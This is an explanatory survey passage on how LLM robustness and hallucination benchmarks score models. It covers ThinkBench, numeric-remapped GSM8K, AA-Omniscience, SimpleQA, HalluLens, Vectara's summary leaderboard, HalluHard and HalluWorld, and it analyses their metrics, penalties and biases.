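Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBench*, altered much harder questions. They started with 500 problems from the 1983 to 2023 editions of AIME, a competition for strong US high-school mathematicians, 30 problems from the 2024 edition, and 198 graduate-level science questions from a set called GPQA Diamond. They made four versions of each, or 2,912 in all:

- One version has a new setting. AI agents choose the setting and rewrite the problem piece by piece, while other agents check that the meaning has survived. A problem about two unknown numbers, for example, becomes one about the growth rates of two plant species, with the same equation.
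- Three versions contain noise. One has typos, and the other two have irrelevant additions, such as a random string of characters or the statement "true is true".

The alterations never change the correct answer. A model's OOD score is the average of its accuracy on the new setting and its lowest accuracy among the three noisy versions. All 16 language models did worse on the altered versions of the older AIME problems. The table shows the accuracies of five of these models, in percent.

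| Model | AIME 1983–2023, original | Altered | AIME 2024, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92.2 | 83.4 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 82.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.2 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| o1-preview | 74.2 | 65.9 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 19.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

Huang and colleagues express each drop as a percentage of the original score. The average drop was 24.9% on the older problems and 11.8% on those from 2024. This makes weak models look especially fragile. GPT-4o lost 29% of its score and o3-mini only 10%, though each lost between 8 and 9 points. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, lost 50% by going from six right answers out of 500 to the equivalent of three.

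They attribute the larger drops on the older problems to contamination, since those problems had been online for years. The original scores partly support this. Human contestants had a median score of about 5 both in 2024 and in earlier years, but o1-preview solved 74% of the older problems and only 50% of those from 2024, which were released after its training data ended. Some of the other models came out later and could have been trained on the 2024 exam as well. The 2024 set also has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, and most of the drops on that set are too small to distinguish from chance.

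The scoring rule could create a drop by itself. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each version of a problem, noisy or not. If the rule takes the worst result from the three noisy versions of each problem, as the formula indicates, the model gets credit for them only when it solves all three, which happens 51% of the time. Its OOD score would be about 66%, even though the alterations had no effect on it. The real distortion is probably smaller, because a model that can solve one version of a problem will usually solve the others. The rule is unlikely to explain why the older AIME problems show larger drops, since it applies to both sets.

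A faulty rewrite would also lower the scores. Three mathematically proficient students checked the altered versions of all 30 problems from 2024 and found that the questions and answers still matched. They did not check the 500 older problems, where scores fell more.

### Changing only the numbers

The automatic method in Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changes the numbers in a word problem while keeping them small, so that the arithmetic stays easy. One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The method works as follows:

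1. A language model extracts a formula, here a + a/d with a = 48 and d = 2. The program checks that it gives the known answer, 72.
2. The model decides which numbers can change and what they must satisfy. The number of friends, for example, has to be a whole number.
3. It proposes new values, a = 30 and d = 5, and the program computes the new answer, 36.
4. The model lists the words that need replacing, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many", and the program replaces them.
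5. A final automatic check discards questions in which the text and the new answer may not match.

Barker and colleagues applied this to questions from GSM8K and from MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of mostly shorter, more regular problems. They used only questions that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had already answered correctly. For GSM8K, 732 of 1,885 altered questions passed the checks. The table shows accuracies in percent.

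| Model | GSM8K, original | Altered | MAWPS, original | Altered | MultiArith, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4 | 74.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Some scores appear to rise because the original scores cover all the questions, while the altered scores cover only the selected ones. The paper's headline GSM8K drops are 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. These are larger than the table suggests because the paper measures every drop from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had answered all the selected questions correctly. Based on their overall scores, Gemma4 must have answered between 80% and 86% of the 1,885 source questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 between 82% and 88%. If the 732 remaining questions are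 typical of these, the real drops are about 6 to 12 points for Gemma4 and 1 to 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

Even the figure for GPT-OSS includes some luck, since it might miss a few of the same questions on a second attempt. But it answered 94% of the full set correctly, and it should do at least that well on questions it has already got right. Luck therefore explains at most about half of its 12-point drop, again assuming the surviving questions are typical. The rest must come from the new numbers or from faulty questions that the automatic checks missed.

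Scores on the altered MAWPS and MultiArith questions are between 97% and 100%. The models may be robust on simple problems, or the tests may be too easy to reveal a weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues raise a similar objection to GSM-Symbolic, because strong models such as GPT-4o handled its variants well. Harder original questions leave more room for scores to drop, but writing many correct and equally difficult variants of them is also harder.

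### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025 did clearly better on the Alice puzzles than the ordinary models before them, but results on other tests are mixed. On the older AIME problems, o3-mini lost about as many points as GPT-4o, though it solved more than four times as many of the altered problems. Gemma4, the newest model in the numeric-remapping study, lost more than the other two under the paper's measure. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many reasoning models, still had trouble with shifted data and counterfactual questions despite strong benchmark scores. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, found similar weaknesses when they changed the length of answer options or replaced irrelevant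 nouns.

In Brittlebench, typos barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, a newer commercial model. But typos are a mild change, and none of the studies of altered mathematics problems described here tested a frontier model from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in the strongest current models.

### Models with similar scores on the original test

Several pairs of models score nearly the same on a standard test but not on altered questions, so robustness does not simply follow ordinary accuracy.

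| Models | Standard test | Scores | Altered or simpler test | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview / s1.1-32B | AIME 1983–2023 | 74.2 / 75.2 | ThinkBench versions | 65.9 / 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) / Gemma4 (31B) | GSM8K | 83.0 / 81.4 | New numbers | 80.6 / 74.2 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B / R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | MATH-500 | 94.5 / 94.3 | Alice's friends puzzle | 53.7 / 0.3 |

The differences in the first two pairs are larger than chance would normally produce with 500 and 732 questions. The third difference is by far the largest, but it comes from six versions of a single puzzle. That puzzle is not an altered form of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Both models in the third pair learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and they also scored within about 3 points of each other on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. The Qwen model was wrong on almost every version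 of the puzzle, so it would score as very steady on a measure based only on differences between versions.

Nezhurina and colleagues list scores for eight reasoning models, including these two. In those scores, the rank correlation between the friends puzzle and the standard tests is about 0.10 for AIME 2024, −0.05 for MATH-500 and 0.43 for GPQA Diamond. Eight models and one puzzle are too few for a precise estimate, but these models' standard scores were poor predictors of how they did on a much easier problem.

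Altered questions therefore provide information that the original score does not, but models rank differently in robustness depending on the alteration. Among the five reasoning models in ThinkBench, s1.1-32B lost the most on the older AIME problems, almost 18 points compared with 9 for DeepSeek-R1. Yet on the friends puzzle, s1.1-32B scored highest of the eight models, with 70% compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1. Boglioni and colleagues similarly found that, in language inference, a model that held up unusually well under one shift did not reliably do so under another.

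## How hallucination is scored when a model answers from memory

ThinkBench and the other tests of altered questions count correct answers, so a response of "I don't know" scores no better than a made-up answer. Hallucination benchmarks record the two separately. The simplest kind consists of short factual questions that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search tools. One such benchmark, AA-Omniscience, has results for many recent models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced it in November 2025 and runs it on new models as they appear.

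### From source document to grade

The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined area of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, revised and filtered the questions, and people only reviewed and validated them. The process has six steps:

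1. The team collects authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and prefers the most recent versions.
2. The agent writes questions from facts in these sources. Each question should have a single short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert in the field would know.
3. The agent revises or removes unsuitable questions. For example, many cases could answer a question about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer depended on one particular document.
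4. Models from many leading companies try the questions, and the team uses the results to keep the set difficult.
5. The model under test receives each question without tools. The prompt asks for the answer alone and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.
6. Another model compares the reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades.

The reference answer to one question, about the heat content of coal coke, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" incorrect. If the model says it can't be certain without checking a source, the reply is graded "not attempted".

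Jackson and colleagues summarize the prompt as telling models to answer only if they are confident. The prompt gives neither a level of confidence nor the penalty for an error, so the threshold for answering depends on the model. Two models with the same knowledge could have different thresholds, depending on how their developers trained them to respond to such instructions.

### Three scores from four counts

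Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. AA-Omniscience combines them into three scores:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer. The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer. It ranges from −100 to 100.

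The table shows results for four models from the November 2025 launch. All values are percentages except the net score. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracies and hallucination rates. The final column ignores partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score | Wrong, of answers given |
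|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 5 | 46 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 | 58 |

GPT-5 failed to answer 61 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 81% of those 61, or about 49. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, failed on 84 and gave a wrong answer to 26% of them, or about 22. Someone who put every question to both models would therefore get a little over twice as many false answers from GPT-5, although its hallucination rate was three times as high. (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The paper has 26%.)

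However, Haiku's answers were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's. About 58% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku declined far more questions, but it also answered far fewer correctly. Fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, although a reader who saw only the 26% might expect about three in four to be.

Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored exactly 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that no model did this. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%.

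### Scores in late 2026

The best scores rose substantially within a year. Late in the original version's use, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, compared with 39% for the best models when the benchmark launched.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published earlier. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new set, though Fable 5.1 scores slightly higher.

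At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Fable 5.1 scored 46. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains in the company's general ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

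The published scores are enough to estimate how often three of these models were right and wrong. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 32% that it got wrong, was therefore about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

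| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

If Argon is close to its upper limit, its net score is almost the same as Fable 5.1's, but the two models behave very differently. On 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would give about 20 more correct answers than Argon and about 20 more false ones.

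### How much a wrong answer should cost

They cancel out only because the net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. Artificial Analysis could have chosen another penalty. If a wrong answer costs k points, the score per 100 questions becomes

score = (% right) − k · (% wrong).

The penalty k also determines when a model should answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) points on average and declining earns none, so the model should answer only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, this threshold is 50%.

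The next table applies five penalties to the same three models. The figures for Argon assume that its accuracy is 48%, the highest it could be.

| Penalty k | Answer if more than | Fable 5.1 | Carbon | Argon, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 33% sure | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% sure | 2 | 45 | 42 |
| 5 | 83% sure | −42 | 36 | 38 |

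Fable 5.1 leads when the penalty is below about 0.5, and Carbon leads above that. Argon can overtake Fable 5.1 once the penalty is above 1, but it needs a penalty of at least about 4 to overtake Carbon. The exact thresholds are uncertain because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores.

The right penalty depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone looking for ideas to check may lose little from a false one, so a penalty near 0 is reasonable. Suppose instead that each right answer saves a legal researcher 10 minutes and each wrong one later takes her 50 minutes to find and undo, which makes her penalty 5. On questions this hard, she would lose time overall by relying on Fable 5.1 but save time with Carbon.

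The ranking at launch also depended on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored about −6 and ranked above GPT-5, which scored about −10. Jackson and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a possible alternative, which would give GPT-5 about 14 and Haiku about 5. The two models change places at a penalty of about 0.8. With a penalty of 0.5, all four models in the launch table would also score above 0, and therefore above a model that always declines.

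These comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way when the penalty changes, but a user could tell Fable 5.1 to answer only when it is 90% sure. If its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, it would withhold most of its errors and still give most of its correct answers, and it might then beat Carbon even with a high penalty. AA-Omniscience uses a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how much such instructions can change a model's caution.

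### When the hallucination rate misleads

The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more, even if it makes no more errors. Model A from the opening example was right on 60 of 100 questions, wrong on 10 and declined 30, so its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it will be right on 80, still wrong on 10, and decline 10. Its hallucination rate doubles to 50%, because the same 10 errors are now half of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly.

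Something similar happened when Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives unusually exact figures for both models on the original version of the benchmark. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores below are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
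| Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

The rate rose by 9 points, although Fable 5.1 gave only about 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave about 1.8 more right answers, which reduced the number of questions it did not answer correctly, and the rate is calculated as a share of those questions. If the number of wrong answers had not changed, the increase in accuracy alone would have raised the rate to 67.1%, which is more than a third of the 9-point increase.

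Each model's rate also comes from a different set of questions, because the total includes only those the model didn't answer correctly. For Fable 5.1, these are roughly the hardest third. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, they were 84% of the original set, including many that stronger models could answer. A model may find it easier to recognize that it doesn't know a very obscure fact, or it may be more likely to confuse that fact with a similar one, so it isn't clear which of the two sets makes it harder to avoid guessing. Comparing models only on questions that all of them missed would remove this difference.

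A model can get a very low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. In the last standings for the benchmark's original version, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score but was not among the three models with the lowest rates. The rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, which Artificial Analysis also reports.

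The most relevant number for someone deciding whether to believe an answer is how often the model is wrong when it gives one. Artificial Analysis does not report this as a main score. On version 1.1, again ignoring partially correct answers, it is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Carbon, compared with 46% to 58% for the four launch models, although the question sets differ.

### Graders, reference answers and hard questions

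A language model grades the answers for all three scores. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the original version because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. Version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Either grader could favor answers written in the style of its own company's models, though Jackson and colleagues raise this concern only about GPT-5, which wrote the questions.

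Some of the grading rules are debatable too. Under the instructions, the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version "1.5.0", so the hallucination count includes answers that are merely incomplete. The grader must also accept 1.75 meters for a person who is 1.73 meters tall, although another rule requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. If a model responds that it doesn't know but suggests two possible names, the grade is "not attempted", so a model can guess without risk as long as it labels the guess as one.

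A change of grader may have affected the scores at least once. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40, and it later listed the model at 43. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its general ranking, which includes AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores in the updated tests. The new graders are a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the difference.

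Errors in the reference answers matter most for models that rarely make mistakes. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that knew the true answers to those questions would have its hallucination rate overstated by one percentage point. This would hardly matter for Fable 5.1, which gets about 22% wrong, but it could account for a quarter to a half of the recorded errors for Argon, which gets 2% to 4% wrong. Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions from the original set in version 1.1.

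The benchmark also counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination. This includes errors a model repeats from its training data, which are not hallucinations under the narrower definition of Bang and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues chose authoritative sources as their standard to measure whether an answer is reliable in practice. Outdated knowledge should have little effect on the original AA-Omniscience scores, because fewer than 2% of the questions depended on facts that first became available in 2025.

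Chance has a small effect on the scores. Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions once. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the net scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.005, presumably meaning half a point on the scale from −100 to 100. This measures only the variation between runs on the same questions. A different set of 3,000 similar questions would typically move Fable 5.1's net score by one or two points, so its two-point deficit to Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that Opus is better. Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 is much too large to be due to chance.

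The published scores for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, which Anthropic's service uses when its safety checks flag a request. These answers made up about 4% of Fable 5.1's output across the tests in the general ranking. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis recorded the switch in about 8% of tasks, mostly in scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

The team selected questions that leading models found hard, so the scores don't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Someone who asks about well-known facts will see fewer errors. The selection can also favor newer models, because questions chosen for the errors of earlier models will cover more of those models' gaps than those of later models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries.

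A model's overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. At the benchmark's launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

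### SimpleQA and questions about things that do not exist

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a similar design, but people wrote its questions. It contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, and a grader model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions are closer to general trivia than those in AA-Omniscience.

SimpleQA has no direct equivalent of the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. OpenAI reports the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly, and combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean. For N questions, of which the model attempts t and gets c right, the F-score simplifies to

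F = 2c / (N + t).

One more attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, and adds 2 to its numerator if the answer is right. On average, an attempt raises the score if its chance of being right is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.30 therefore gains from a guess with only a 16% chance of being right, whereas the AA-Omniscience net score rewards an answer only above 50%. The F-score favors guessing much more than the net score does, especially for weak models, because their threshold is lower.

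Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark includes a test with short questions about Wikipedia topics. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not refuse. The test also measures how often the model refuses answerable questions, so a model can't score well on both measures by refusing everything.

These totals produce very different percentages from the same answers. An example is the two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA, where o4-mini almost never declined to answer and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions.

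| Wrong answers as a share of | Benchmark that uses this total | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | SimpleQA, for its "incorrect" grade | 75% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | HalluLens, short questions | 76% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | AA-Omniscience | 99% | 33% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on all three measures, but its "hallucination rate" could be 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on which one is used. Figures from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared unless they use the same total. Even then, the questions would differ in difficulty.

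HalluLens also asks about things that do not exist. Some of the names combine parts of real ones, such as the names of medicines or animals. Others belong to invented businesses, events or products, like the Hong Kong bookshop Storyhouse. The model passes if it says that it doesn't know the thing or that the thing may not exist, and fails if it describes the thing as real. The score is the share of these questions that the model fails.

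This avoids two of the problems with AA-Omniscience. No model can know more than another about a nonexistent bookshop, so differences in knowledge don't change the total, and every model gets the same questions. But the test covers only one kind of hallucination. A model that has learned not to answer questions about unfamiliar names may still give a wrong date for a real court case, because the case's name is familiar even though its date is not. The result should also be reported with the model's refusal rate on questions about real things.

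## How hallucination is scored in summaries, long answers and conversations

A short factual question has one reference answer, but a request for a summary or a page of legal advice has none. The response may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. To score it, a benchmark needs something to check the statements against and a rule for combining the results into one number. Benchmark builders have checked statements against a document the user supplies, the sources the model cites, or a simulated world whose exact state a program tracks.

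### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on summaries since 2023. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives an article and must summarize it in at most 20% of its length, using only what the article contains. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarize it.
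2. HHEM, Vectara's own detection model, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1.
3. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the number of summaries that contain a hallucination divided by the number of articles the model summarized. Articles the model refuses to summarize aren't counted, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also reports how many articles each model summarized, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

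The rate is the share of summaries in which the detector finds at least one unsupported statement, so a summary with one wrong date counts as much as one that is invented throughout. Models that write longer summaries therefore run a greater risk of being flagged. If each statement had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported and the detector caught every error, it would flag about 5% of summaries with five statements and 18% of those with twenty. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but does not adjust the rate for it.

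The first version of the test had 1,000 articles, and the best models' scores eventually became too close to tell the models apart. The latest dataset has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). About half are deliberately complex, such as a manual that explains how a chip starts up. Hallucination rates rose on the new dataset, especially for long and complex articles. When the dataset launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara keeps the articles private, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the detector's results.

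Vectara's own researchers, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), point to limitations in current detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and describe an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge gives a general language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked, then has the model judge new text. The test covers summaries, answers to questions about documents, and descriptions of data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates for twelve models, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba.

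Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark also supplies a document, but it counts successes across all requests, so a model can't improve its score by refusing. Judge models first check whether a reply adequately addresses the user's request, then whether the document supports everything in the reply. A reply that fails either check scores zero. Three judge models from different companies score each reply, and the benchmark averages their scores. Google DeepMind later combined this benchmark with tests of memory, web search and image questions in the FACTS Benchmark Suite.

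Artificial Analysis applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to legal work in its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

Many users supply no document and expect the model to find or remember the facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) covers this situation with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every prompt includes an instruction for the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

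For law, research and medicine, the checking works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims that come with a citation, and the program samples up to five of them.
2. A judge model searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds, and the program retrieves full texts, including PDFs.
3. The program selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim. The claim is a hallucination if either answer is no.

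The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the judge could check.

Suppose a user asks about OpenAI's SimpleQA and gets this invented answer: "SimpleQA has 4,326 questions (Wei et al., 2024). They cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge (Wei et al., 2024). A sequel, SimpleQA-Court, covers legal cases (Wei et al., 2025). Many developers use SimpleQA."

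| Claim | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,326 questions | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge | Yes | No, since the answers should not change over time | Hallucinated |
| A sequel on legal cases | No | No | Hallucinated |
| Many developers use it | No citation | Not checked | Left out |

Two of the three checked claims fail, so the rate is 67%. Fan and colleagues use the error about time-sensitive knowledge as their own example, because a reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss it.

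The result depends on how the program divides the text into claims. If it separated the true claim about "diverse topics" from the false one about "time-sensitive knowledge", the rate would be two in four, or 50%. A benchmark that marks the answer as a whole would fail it. A model that wrote only the first sentence would have a rate of 0%. Sampling the same number of claims from each answer limits the effect of length, but it doesn't penalize a model for leaving out useful information.

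Programming needs a different rule because an answer may define its own functions, which a web search wouldn't find. The judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The overall average gives the four subjects equal weight, although the programming score is a percentage of responses and the other three are percentages of claims.

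The table shows two of the strongest models in the study with and without web search. All values are hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
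| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search roughly halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming, but these increases could be due to chance. On research questions, search cut citations of wrong or nonexistent papers from 28% to 6% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Failures of content fell by a smaller proportion, from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Claude. In the invented example, a search would show that SimpleQA-Court doesn't exist, but the model would have to read the real paper to correct the other error. Fan and colleagues note that the models often could not open the PDFs they found.

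The 60% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from questions that ask for specialized details, and it counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so it doesn't measure how much of what the model tells its users is false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, its verdicts matched people's 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two people judging the same claims agreed 92.5% of the time on the second question.

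In the three subjects with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. A model's input includes its earlier answers, so it can repeat their mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers came up again, so direct repetition probably explains only part of the increase. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn. Those conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less for the model to invent.

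### Questions about a simulated world

Web searches can miss evidence, and judges can misread it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by testing models on small worlds that a program tracks completely. Each world is written as W = (S, H, R), where S is its possible states, H the history of what has happened, and R the rules. A view function determines how much of the world the model sees. A conflict policy determines which source to believe when two disagree. For example, a robot should trust what it observes over a signpost. The world, view function and conflict policy together determine the right answer to each question. A hallucination is an answer that contradicts the world, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get such an answer.

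The benchmark has three settings. One consists of simple rooms on a grid, with doors, floods and fires. Another uses chess positions. The third uses long text logs of an AI agent working on a Linux computer. The questions ask the model to read off something in view, remember an earlier state, predict the effect of an action, combine several pieces of information, or recognize that the answer can't be determined. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, had the lowest overall rate in every setting. Its rates by type of question, in percent, were:

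| Type of question | Grid rooms | Chess | Computer logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Cause and effect | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Several pieces combined | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Cannot be determined | 0.1 | not tested | 23.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the leading models have nearly solved perception. The results from the grid rooms support this, but the chess results are less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning got only 1.7% of perception questions wrong in the grid rooms but 22.7% in chess. However, the chess perception questions ask whether one piece can capture another or whether a piece is undefended, and answering them takes more than reading the board.

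Most of the strongest models were still wrong on 20% to 31% of the questions about predicting events in the grid rooms, such as which tiles will be passable after a flood has spread. With extra reasoning, the error rate rose from 20% to 25% for Opus 4.6 and from 20% to 24% for Sonnet 4.6, the two Claude models tested with and without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

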